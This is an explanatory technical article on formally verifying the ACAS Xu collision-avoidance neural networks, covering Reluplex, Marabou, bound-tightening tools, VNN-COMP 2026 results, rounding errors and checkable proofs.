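Reluplex can sometimes determine a node's state by tightening bounds, without a split. It uses an equation in the tableau to compute the lowest and highest values that one variable can take, given the bounds on the others. To find the lowest value, it takes the lower bound of each variable with a positive weight and the upper bound of each variable with a negative weight.

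This technique can solve the UNSAT example without a split if it also works backwards from the output. Since y is at least 1.5 and f₂ is at most 1, f₁ = y − f₂ must be at least 0.5. A positive f₁ means the first node is active, so x = f₁ is also at least 0.5. Then b₂ is negative, so f₂ is 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. This contradicts the requirement that y be at least 1.5.

Ordinary simplex programs tighten bounds sparingly because it takes time. It is worthwhile in Reluplex because tighter bounds can establish a ReLU's state, and the program never has to split on a ReLU whose state is known. The program tightened one variable's bounds after each pivot and went through the whole tableau every few thousand pivots. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others. If splitting on 30 of the 300 ReLUs were always enough, there would be at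 most 2^30 cases, or about a billion, instead of 2^300.

Conflict analysis saves more work by letting the program undo several splits at once. Suppose the program is eight splits deep when it finds a variable whose lower bound is above its upper bound. It then checks which splits led to the contradiction. If the fifth was the last one involved, no choice at the sixth, seventh or eighth can remove the contradiction, so the program undoes all three and returns to the fifth.

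Another shortcut helps only with finding violations. If b's lower bound is only slightly below 0, Reluplex can raise it to 0 and treat the node as active. Any solution it then finds is genuine, but if it finds none, the original query may still have a solution in the small range it excluded.

### Why Reluplex is sound and complete

A SAT answer is correct because Reluplex never loosens the original constraints. Pivots only rearrange equations, and bounds only become tighter, so values that satisfy the final equations, bounds and ReLU pairs also satisfy the original ones.

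Reluplex returns UNSAT when every branch of its search ends in failure. This proves that there is no violation, because no step of the search can rule out a violation that exists. Pivoting rearranges the equations without changing their solutions, tightening bounds removes only values that no solution can take, and a case split leaves any violation in at least one half. If a violation existed, some branch would therefore always contain it, and simplex could not report failure there.

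The method is complete because the search always ends. Reluplex repairs each ReLU only a limited number of times before splitting on it, and no branch can contain more than 300 splits. Once a branch has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, it is an ordinary simplex problem, and known rules for choosing pivots guarantee an answer in finite time.

These arguments assume exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues' program rounds numbers for speed, so the soundness proof does not fully cover it.

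### Comparison with general-purpose solvers

Earlier specialised tools had verified only very small networks, with 10 to 20 hidden nodes. Katz and colleagues also tried five existing general-purpose solvers. Four of them, CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat, are SMT solvers. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and these programs combine a search through either/or choices with reasoning about arithmetic. They received each ReLU as an if-then-else statement. The fifth, Gurobi, solves linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. For Gurobi, the researchers described each ReLU with two switches, on and off, which must be 0 or 1 and add up to 1, and a very large constant M:

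- f ≥ 0;
- b − f ≤ M · off and f − b ≤ M · off;
- f ≤ M · on and b ≤ M · on.

If the node is on, the second line forces f = b, and the third has no effect because M is so large. If it is off, the third line forces f = 0 and b ≤ 0, and the second has no effect.

The test consisted of eight simple queries on two of the ACAS Xu networks. For each query, the solvers had to determine whether one of the scores could reach a certain value. They had a four-hour limit.

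| Solver | Queries solved | Time for each solved query |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 second |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 | 34 minutes and 2 hours 43 minutes |
| Z3 | 0 | – |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |

All eight queries were satisfiable, so the test compared how well the solvers find solutions, not how well they prove that none exists. Reluplex also differs from the SMT solvers in its arithmetic, as well as in lazy splitting. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results partly to their exact arithmetic, which is much slower than Reluplex's rounded arithmetic.

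Gurobi's results are more informative about splitting. According to its logs, it was fast whenever it could answer without a case split and ran out of time whenever it needed one. The choice of M may have made this worse. Gurobi starts by allowing fractional values for the switches, and if M is very large, a switch that is only 0.1% on hardly restricts f. Sälzer and Lange describe a version of this encoding with separate constants for each node. Using smaller constants matched to each node's range would have given Gurobi tighter constraints to start from.

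## What did Reluplex prove about the ACAS Xu networks?

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks and used Reluplex to check them. Some of the properties apply to nearly all of the 45 networks and others to only one, which makes 171 combinations of property and network. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of these, reported a violation in 36 and timed out in 5. The times and split counts below exclude the searches that timed out.

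| | Requirement | Networks tested | Verdict | Hours | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship, COC's score is at most 1,500 | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 109.6 | 1,522,384 |
| 2 | In the same encounters, COC is never the worst advisory | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23.0 | 372,903 |
| 3 | If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the advisory is not COC | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 | 52,080 |
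| 4 | If the intruder is close ahead and flying the same way but more slowly, the advisory is not COC | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 | 23,940 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | 1 | proved | 5.4 | 58,914 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is COC | 1 | proved | 50.1 | 548,496 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – | – |
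| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was weak left, the advisory is COC or weak left | 1 | violated | 11.1 | 116,697 |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is strong left even though the previous one was weak right | 1 | proved | 27.7 | 227,002 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is COC (tested after a strong left) | 1 | proved | 5.5 | 88,520 |

### Two properties in full

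Each property gives a range for each of the five inputs. The previous advisory and τ are set only by the choice of network, so to represent "vertical separation is large" in property 7, Katz and colleagues tested the network for τ = 100 seconds.

| | Property 3 | Property 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ (feet) | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction of intruder θ (radians) | −0.06 to 0.06 | −π to π |
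| Relative heading ψ (radians) | 3.10 to π | −π to π |
| Ownship speed (feet per second) | 980 or more | 100 to 1,200 |
| Intruder speed (feet per second) | 960 or more | 0 to 1,200 |
| Required output | COC does not have the lowest score | neither strong turn has the lowest score |

In property 3, the intruder is within 3.4 degrees of the ownship's nose and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The range for ψ covers small deviations to one side only, so it excludes the mirror-image headings, from −π to −3.10. Katz and colleagues tested every network except the three for a previous advisory of COC and a τ of 60, 80 or 100 seconds. They presumably left these out because an aircraft that is clear of conflict and won't lose vertical separation for at least a minute may not need to turn.

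Property 7 covers the network's whole input range, so bound tightening can fix few ReLUs as active or inactive without case splitting. Katz and colleagues attribute the timeout to the large input region and the particular network.

### The violations

Katz and colleagues tested Property 2 on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and it failed on 35 of them. They judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

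This explanation seems incomplete because property 2 is violated only if COC is the worst of the five advisories. A bias towards continuing left could explain why a left turn scores better than COC, but not why right turns do too. A better argument for leniency is that the property's region includes intruders in every direction. An ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second or more would reach an intruder straight ahead in about 45 to 55 seconds. TCAS II warns crews at up to 48 seconds, so an alert in that situation is not obviously wrong.

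*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) found that two of the 35 violations were rounding errors and that property 2 holds on both networks. Running the two counterexamples through the networks would have exposed the mistake. Violations are widespread on other networks. On the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 60 seconds, at least 2.35% of the property's input region violates it, according to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023).

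The violation of property 8 was a real fault in a network. The property concerns an intruder behind the ownship and to its right, flying in nearly the same direction, with 100 seconds left until vertical separation is lost. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised something other than COC or weak left, and the network's advice differed from the score table's. The developers had already seen this discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

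The five timeouts are not evidence for or against the properties. Wang and colleagues' faster program later finished both property 1 and property 7.

### Running time and case splits

The completed searches took 877,353 seconds, or just over ten days. Property 1 took 45% of that time, an average of 2.7 hours per network. Property 3 took an average of 11 minutes per network, while the single proof of property 6 took more than two days.

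Reluplex made about three million case splits in all these searches together, far fewer than the 2^300 combinations of ReLU states in a single network. Katz and colleagues recorded how deeply the splits were nested in each search. For property 3, the maximum depth averaged 22, so each branch left most of the 300 ReLUs unsplit. A branch that ends in a contradiction after 22 splits rules out all 2^278 combinations of the remaining ReLU states at once. If every branch had gone 22 splits deep, the search would have needed about four million splits per network. It needed only about 1,240 because most branches reached a contradiction much earlier.

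The nesting was deeper for the other properties except property 4, averaging 44 to 69. The only successful proof of property 2 is listed with 88,388 splits in 463 seconds, or about 190 per second, while the other searches made two to four per second. Either the split count or the time may be a misprint, though correcting it would probably not change the total much.

### Robustness to small changes in the input

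To write the ten properties, someone had to decide which advisory was right in each region. Robustness, the requirement that a small change in the input should not change the output much, is more general and applies to any network.

Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same advisory for every input whose five values are each within δ of x's. Reluplex can check this like any other property, with a small box around x as the region. δ is probably in the networks' rescaled units, since the developers normalised the inputs for training, according to a tutorial from the software-analysis project Frama-C. If so, a δ of 0.1 allows the distance to change by about 6,000 feet, and a δ of 0.01 by about 600.

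The test used one network, five arbitrarily chosen points and five values of δ: 0.01, 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. At three of the points, Reluplex proved the network robust for every δ. At the other two, it proved robustness for 0.01 and 0.025, but for each larger δ it found a nearby input that produced a different advisory. Proofs took far longer for larger δ. At the fifth point, the time rose from 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 to about four hours for δ = 0.1.

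A change of advisory near x can be correct, because every network has boundaries where one advisory gives way to another, and a point close to a boundary should not be robust. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed defining robustness by the scores instead, requiring every score to change by less than a set amount, ε, when the input changes by up to δ. They tested five points with δ = 0.018. Three passed with ε = 0.01, a fourth needed 0.02 and the fifth needed 0.03. The last proof took 10.6 hours on one machine and 2.5 hours on five.

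Five points are too few to show much about the rest of the input range. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports that an analysis of 25 points on one ACAS Xu network suggested the network may drift towards COC whatever the original advisory. An earlier study, also of 25 points, reached a different conclusion. The 2024 paper warns that both samples are too small to support a valid result.

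Proving global robustness would remove the need to choose individual points. Global robustness requires that for any two inputs in a region that differ by at most δ, each score differs by less than ε. The region can be the whole input range. To check this, Reluplex needs two copies of the network, one for each input, so it has to handle 600 ReLUs instead of 300. Neither input is confined to a small box, so bound tightening also fixes fewer ReLUs as active or inactive. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for networks with a few dozen nodes, so they could not prove it for any of the ACAS Xu networks. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) points out that global robustness is the property one would want to show for a certifiable system.

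### How much the properties cover

Two of the networks' developers, Julian and Kochenderfer, helped write the ten properties. The properties were meant to check that the networks do not advise unnecessary turns, that regions with the same advisory contain no stray exceptions, and that strong turns do not appear when τ is large. These aims are sensible, but the properties are only examples of them and do not cover everything the system must do.

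The choice of networks is also uneven. Properties 5 to 10 each cover only one of the 45 networks, and Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) complain in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* that nobody has clearly explained why. Property 5 covers an intruder on the left when the previous advisory was COC, but none of the ten properties covers the mirror image, an equally close intruder on the right. Wang and colleagues later added five properties, including one for this mirror image and one that extends property 5 to two more networks.

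Most of the regions are tiny. If we treat property 7's ranges as the whole input space, property 3 covers 0.5% of the distances, 1.9% of the directions, 0.7% of the relative headings and 20% of each aircraft's speeds. Multiplying these gives about one part in 40 million of the space.

| Property | Share of one network's input range |
|---|---|
| 7 (timed out) | all of it |
| 8 (violated) | 1 in 920 |
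| 6 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 9 | 1 in 32 million |
| 3 | 1 in 40 million |
| 5 | 1 in 180 million |
| 4 | zero, because it allows only one exact relative heading |

The two largest regions belong to properties that Reluplex did not prove. For any one network, the regions where Reluplex proved a property add up to at most 0.07% of the input range. Much of that comes from property 1, which only limits COC's score and does not require a particular advisory.

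Volume is a crude measure, since a small region could contain the most dangerous encounters. But property 3 is weak even allowing for that. The aircraft in its region approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. By then, a strong turn would have moved the ownship about 22 feet sideways. In property 5, the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, already within the 500 feet that define the horizontal part of a near mid-air collision. Proofs in these regions show that the networks' advisories are consistent there, but not that the networks alert early enough.

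Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *DeepSafe*, tried to choose regions more systematically. They took the 2.7 million table entries behind one network and grouped neighbouring entries with the same advisory into about 7,100 clusters. The network should give a cluster's advisory at every point in that cluster. Reluplex checked the 40 densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours each. It proved 18 safe and found violations in 6. In most of the others, it ran out of time for at least one advisory.

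Even the 18 proofs cover only part of their clusters. The clusters are balls, but Reluplex can only handle regions with flat sides, so Gopinath and colleagues checked a diamond-shaped region inside each one. With five inputs, the diamond fills only about 5% of the ball.

On the developers' advice about which violations mattered, Gopinath and colleagues searched again with the heading and both speeds fixed at typical values for each cluster. They still found violations in four of the six clusters. Experts on ACAS Xu confirmed that these were real errors but considered them borderline cases of little importance.

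As with property 2, people decided how much the violation mattered after they had seen it. That can be reasonable, because a counterexample may result from a badly written requirement as easily as from a bad network. The developers could settle the question for property 8 by looking at the table, but for property 2 Katz and colleagues relied on their own view of what the networks should do, which they revised after 35 networks had failed. The 130 successful proofs gave them no such reason to reconsider a requirement, so they could easily have missed a poorly chosen property that the networks happen to satisfy. Boniol and colleagues have since checked the ten properties on ACAS Xu score tables and found that several, including 5 and 7, fail on some of the tables.

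## How did Marabou and later tools speed up the proofs, and how far can their answers be trusted?

Reluplex took just over ten days of computing to finish its ACAS Xu searches. In 2026, a program named PyRAT answered 186 queries about the same 45 networks in about five minutes, the sum of the times listed for each query in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

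Newer hardware accounts for part of the difference, since PyRAT ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor. Current tools also calculate much tighter limits on a network's outputs than Reluplex did, so they need fewer case splits.

### What Marabou changed

The Reluplex researchers released a successor, Marabou, in 2019. They rewrote the program from scratch, with their own implementation of simplex, and added support for nodes that output the largest of several values. Marabou could also read networks from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, and divide a query among several processors.

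*Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that has replaced most of Reluplex's parts. This version reads the two file formats that most verification tools now share, ONNX for networks and VNN-LIB for properties, and handles more than ten types of nonlinear function. Some of these, such as the S-shaped sigmoid, have no straight pieces, so no number of case splits can make them linear. Marabou encloses such a curve between straight lines and adds more lines where the enclosure allows a false counterexample.

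Marabou's case splits now take less computation. It gives each ReLU an extra variable, a = f − b, where b is the ReLU's input and f is its output. This variable is never negative. The node is active if a = 0 and inactive if f = 0, so a split only changes bounds and leaves the equations in the simplex tableau the same. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, this more than halved the running time of the simplex part.

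Reluplex repairs one mismatched ReLU pair at a time, and each repair can break another pair. Marabou 2.0 also changes this step by adding up the mismatches of all the pairs and looking for values that reduce the total. If the total reaches zero, Marabou has found a solution. If the search gets stuck, it splits on the ReLU that it estimates to have the largest effect on the total.

Reluplex treated the network as a list of equations. Marabou 2.0 uses the equations to identify which nodes form each layer, and carries bounds forward from layer to layer. It repeats this after every split.

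Finally, Marabou can divide a query into independent parts and give them to idle processors, dividing a part again if it is too hard. For networks with ten inputs or fewer, which include the ACAS Xu networks, it divides the input ranges. For networks with more inputs, it splits on ReLUs. Alternatively, every processor can work on the whole query with a different random seed, since the search for a solution is partly random.

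Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications, none of them ACAS Xu. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 of the queries and at least ten times as fast on 263, and its median peak memory use fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition, ahead of every other tool that used no graphics processor, but it did not enter in 2025 or 2026. Its recent ACAS Xu results come from a slower version that produces checkable proofs.

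### Tighter bounds instead of case splits

The small network with hidden nodes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) shows why tighter bounds help. The question was whether its output y can reach 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Tracking only the range of each node gives an upper bound of 2 on y, which is too high to rule out 1.5.

The triangle relaxation gives a better limit. Between b = −1 and b = 1, the graph of f = ReLU(b) runs flat along zero and then rises to 1. The smallest convex region that contains this graph is a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Three linear constraints describe it:

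- f ≥ 0;
- f ≥ b;
- f ≤ (b + 1)/2.

If a node's weighted sum b lies between a negative bound l and a positive bound u, the third constraint on its output f becomes f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

In the small network, b is x for the first node and −x for the second. The upper limits are therefore

f₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and f₂ ≤ (−x + 1)/2,

and adding them gives y ≤ 1. The output cannot reach 1.5, and the proof needs no case split. It works because the limits are formulas in x rather than fixed numbers. When one rises, the other falls by the same amount.

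The triangles also contain points that the network cannot produce. At x = 0 they allow an output of 1, while the true output is 0. In a network with six hidden layers these errors accumulate, and the limits may become too loose to prove the property.

Solving a linear problem with a triangle for every node is slow. DeepPoly (2019) and the closely related CROWN save time by keeping only one upper and one lower line for each node. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is either f ≥ 0 or f ≥ b. The program then substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until it has a bound on the output in terms of the inputs alone. On the small network this again gives y ≤ 1. Marabou 2.0 uses DeepPoly by default for its layer-by-layer bounds.

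DeepPoly uses abstract interpretation, which replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, use zonotopes, another kind of simple set. A zonotope encloses each ReLU between two parallel lines, here f = b/2 and f = b/2 + 1/2. Adding the bounds for the two nodes cancels x and puts y between 0 and 1.

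### How the tools divide harder problems

If the bounds are too loose, a complete tool has to divide the problem and try again on the parts. Wang and colleagues' program, ReluVal, divides the input region and keeps formulas rather than ranges where it can. When two active nodes both compute x, for x between 0 and 1, the formulas give a difference of zero, but ranges alone would only place it between −1 and 1.

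However, ReluVal drops the formula at any node that might be either active or inactive. On the small network, it therefore starts with the loose limit of 2, then halves the input range. In each half, the state of both nodes is known, so ReluVal can keep the formula, y = x or y = −x, and the limit is 1. When a network has several inputs, ReluVal halves the range of the one that seems to influence the output most. Splitting input ranges suits the ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs.

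Two other tools, nnenum from Stony Brook University and NNV from Vanderbilt University, can calculate the exact set of outputs. They represent a set of values as a star set, which consists of linear formulas in a few variables and linear constraints on those variables. A layer's weighted sums change only the formulas. If a ReLU could be either active or inactive, the program splits the set in two along the boundary and sets the node's value to zero in the inactive part. The small network produces two pieces, one for each half of the input range, and neither reaches 1.5. Because the sets are exact, NNV can also construct the complete set of inputs that violate a property, while most tools return a single counterexample. The number of pieces can grow very quickly, so both tools try approximate sets first.

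The tool α-β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses branch and bound. It calculates linear bounds as CROWN does, splits the problem if they are inconclusive, and discards every part where the new bounds rule out a violation. The α and β in its name are two sets of adjustable numbers that tighten the bounds.

Each α sets the slope of a lower line, f ≥ αb. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, and the best choice depends on the question. For a lower limit on the small network's output, setting α = 1 for the first node and α = 0 for the second gives y ≥ x, and x can be as low as −1, while setting α = 0 for both gives y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum. The program improves the α values step by step, much as training improves a network's weights.

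The β values let the program use a split. If the first node is active, x cannot be negative, but the limit y ≥ x ignores this and still allows y to be −1. Because x is not negative in this part, subtracting β times x from the right-hand side keeps the limit valid and gives y ≥ x − βx. With β = 1, this becomes y ≥ 0. In such a small network, the program could shorten the range of x instead. In a deep network, a split concerns a hidden node, and the program uses β to include that information in the calculation.

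Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do well, so α-β-CROWN can bound many parts of a problem at once. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines similar bounds with a technique from logic solvers. When one part of the search fails, NeuralSAT records which combination of ReLU states caused the failure and avoids that combination elsewhere.

### ACAS Xu in the verification competition

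Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in the Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Seven took part in 2025, and α-β-CROWN won overall, followed by NeuralSAT and PyRAT (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

The ACAS Xu part of the 2026 competition tested properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. That was 15 more than Katz and colleagues had tried. Each tool had 116 seconds per instance, which kept its total time under six hours.

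| Tool | Proved | Violation found | Solved, of 186 | Wrong or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 |
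| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 |

Ladner and colleagues also list the verdict and times for each instance, apparently in order of property and network. If that is the order, the results settle some questions that Reluplex left open. Property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex timed out, and PyRAT proved it in under three seconds on each. Property 7, on which Reluplex also timed out, is false, and α-β-CROWN found a violation in 0.37 seconds. Vibecheck proved property 6 in 8.4 seconds, whereas Reluplex had taken more than two days.

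The competition also tested properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that Katz and colleagues had left out, and both properties fail on all three.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample, calculates linear bounds on the whole region, and stops if neither gives an answer. It still proved 54 of the 139 true properties, all without a case split. Its developer entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish between good tools. ACAS Xu is close to that point, since three tools had perfect scores, though SuperSimple failed on half the instances.

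New versions of the benchmark are harder. The VNN-LIB 2.0 format, new in 2026, can express properties that involve several networks, or one network at several inputs. Reluplex could not handle such comparisons for ACAS Xu because they doubled the number of ReLUs. α-β-CROWN solved all 50 instances in one new set, "isomorphic ACAS Xu", and PyRAT solved 40. In another set of 50, "monotonic ACAS Xu", every property was false.

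### What the competition can and cannot detect

The three leading tools agreed on every ACAS Xu instance. Agate, ACT and nnenum made different kinds of mistakes. Agate correctly found violations on 46 instances, but a late bug in its output code corrupted the inputs it reported as evidence. ACT's three penalties appear to fall on properties 5, 9 and 10, which other tools proved, so it must have reported violations that do not exist. The nnenum tool was penalized once, on a network that violates property 2.

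A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so guessing was a bad strategy. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to produce an input that demonstrates it. A false claim that a property holds is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

SobolBox samples many inputs, searches for extreme outputs near the most promising ones, and reports that a property holds if the outputs it finds stay within the permitted range. This tests the property without proving it, and the tool's developer describes these verdicts as unsound. Yet SobolBox received full credit for 115 of them on ACAS Xu, because no tool could show that any was wrong.

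The competition also includes SoundnessBench, a benchmark designed to catch false proofs. It contains planted violations that are hard for ordinary searches to find. α-β-CROWN received one penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight.

Developers at Stony Brook University made Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and describe it as "vibe-coded". It came second overall and gave no wrong answers. This is strong evidence that the program works, but it comes from testing, which formal verification is supposed to improve on. The evidence for a hand-written verifier also comes from testing, unless someone has proved the verifier correct.

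Even a counterexample can be hard to check if it only just violates a property. The organisers used to accept inputs and outputs that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the region. If the output falls short of a violation by less than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but the result no longer counts against a tool that proved the property.

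### Rounding errors in the solver

Borderline cases arise because computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the answer. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000, and subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0. If the computer does the subtraction before adding the 1, it gets 1.

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower, and a search can involve millions of pivots. To limit rounding errors, Katz and colleagues had the program avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers, since these magnify errors. The program also periodically substituted its current values into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded a set limit, it rebuilt the tableau from the original equations in a short series of pivots, which accumulates less error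 than the long series it replaces.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these measures do not guarantee soundness. The check and the rebuilding also use rounded arithmetic, and rebuilding the tableau does not undo bounds the program has already derived from it. If rounding has made one of those bounds slightly too tight, the bound may exclude the only violation, and the search will then return UNSAT with no sign of an error. A false SAT is easier to detect because the counterexample can be run through the network.

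Reluplex made at least one mistake on ACAS Xu. It reported violations of property 2 on 35 of 36 networks, and Wang and colleagues attributed two of these to rounding. The 2026 list shows violations on only 34 of the same networks. The difference could come from one false violation, or from two false violations and one false proof that the property holds.

An attacker can also exploit rounding errors. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently searched a trained network that a complete verifier had declared robust for inputs that disprove the claim. They also constructed networks with structures and weights that make an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Ordinary ACAS Xu networks are not built to deceive a verifier, so the second attack provides little evidence about how often errors occur in practice. But the first attack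 used an existing network, and both show that a verifier's result can be wrong even when its method is sound in theory.

One remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The computed range is then slightly too wide but still includes every possible value, so rounding can make a proof fail but cannot produce a false one. PyRAT's developers promise this kind of soundness on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, which PyRAT can also use. Its machine in the 2026 competition had a graphics processor.

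### Proofs that another program can check

Another remedy is to have the verifier produce evidence that a simpler program can check. For a SAT answer, the counterexample is that evidence. For an UNSAT answer, Marabou can record a proof tree that follows its search, in which each fork is a case split and each leaf is a subproblem whose linear constraints cannot all hold at once.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that every such contradiction has a short proof in the form of a list of weights, one for each equation. Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding the results gives a single equation that no values within the bounds can satisfy.

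On the small network, a search that splits on the first ReLU gives a proof with two leaves. In the active case, the equations combine to

x + f₂ − y = 0.

But x is at most 1, f₂ is 0, and the query requires y to be at least 1.5, so the left-hand side is at most −0.5. The checker only has to do this sum and confirm that the result is negative, without finding the weights or deciding where to split. The proof has to justify f₂ being 0 in a separate entry, called a lemma, because this follows from the second ReLU and not from the linear equations. The inactive case ends in the same contradiction with the roles of the two nodes reversed.

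Wu and colleagues report that Marabou produced the first such proofs for the ACAS Xu networks, covering 113 of 180 queries. Together the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of them, and a separate SMT solver confirmed the rest.

The proofs are very large because Marabou records every lemma it derives, even those no contradiction uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) shortens them in two stages. The program first traces back from each contradiction and deletes the lemmas that nothing depends on. It then removes lemmas that make a contradiction stronger than necessary. If the left-hand side is at most −2 with a lemma and at most −1 without it, the lemma can be removed, because a maximum of −1 still rules out zero.

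They tested this on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, limiting each query to five hours and 16 GB of memory. The averages below cover the queries that every version solved. Proof size counts leaves and lemmas.

| | Original | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average proof size | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Average time to check a proof | 66.4 s | 8.7 s | 7.8 s |
| Average time to answer a query | 266 s | 300 s | 295 s |
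| Properties proved | 82 | 107 | 104 |
| Violations found | 41 | 44 | 44 |
| Out of memory | 57 | 0 | 11 |
| Out of time | 0 | 29 | 21 |

With both stages, the proofs were 82.5% smaller and took 88.3% less time to check, but answering a query took 10.7% longer. Saving memory mattered most in practice. The first stage alone let Marabou prove 25 more properties than before.

Checkable proofs are still much harder to obtain than answers alone. By the competition's verdicts, 135 of these 180 queries have no violation. Marabou proved at most 107 of them here, with a limit of five hours per query. Five competition tools settled all 135 within 116 seconds per query, but they ran on more powerful machines and did not produce proofs. Many of their faster methods do not yet produce proofs in this form. Isac and colleagues describe adding abstract interpretation as future work, because the proof would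 have to justify each linear bound on a ReLU. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs for UNSAT answers.

The checker can also have faults. One ACAS Xu query either failed the check or ran out of memory, depending on the version, and Isac and colleagues suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable on it. Isac, Katz and others have been building a formally verified checker that uses exact arithmetic, but as of late 2025 they had not yet extended it to the lemmas.

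### The verified network and the code that flies

Even a flawless proof applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but an aircraft would run a program that rounds. Isac and colleagues note that verifiers currently assume an ideal implementation, and that modelling a particular one remains a challenge for the whole field. Checking Marabou's proof more carefully does not solve this problem, because rounding can make the program differ from the verified network even when the solver has made no mistake.

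Suppose a proof shows that COC never has the lowest score in some region, but at one point its score is only 0.0000001 above that of weak left. Rounding in the aircraft's computer could make COC's score the lowest, and the system would then advise COC. Two computers with the same weights could give different advisories if they add numbers in a different order. The competition avoids such disputes by testing every counterexample with one fixed version of one program. This makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues point out that the program's output is also rounded and may not match the exact value.

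An engineer could allow for rounding by proving a stronger property, such as that COC's score is always at least 0.01 higher than some other advisory's, and then showing separately that the flight code's total rounding error is less than half that margin. The ten ACAS Xu properties include no such margin, so proving them doesn't show what the code will do when two scores are nearly equal.

Besides rounding, errors in the surrounding software can produce a wrong advisory from a correctly verified network. That software has to rescale the inputs, choose the right one of 45 networks, and treat the lowest score as the best advisory, and it may adjust the scores afterwards. The property itself can also be wrong if someone converts feet or radians into the network's units incorrectly. Wu and colleagues call the difference between a requirement in ordinary units and its numerical version the "embedding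 gap". The programming language Vehicle, which uses Marabou as its default verifier, lets engineers write the requirement in the problem's own terms and translates it for the solver.

These problems affect counterexamples less than they affect proofs. An engineer can run a counterexample through the complete flight software, with its real arithmetic and unit conversions, and see which advisory it produces. An UNSAT result provides no single input to test, so showing that it holds on the aircraft requires a further argument about the code.

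## Do proofs about the network show that aircraft will not collide?

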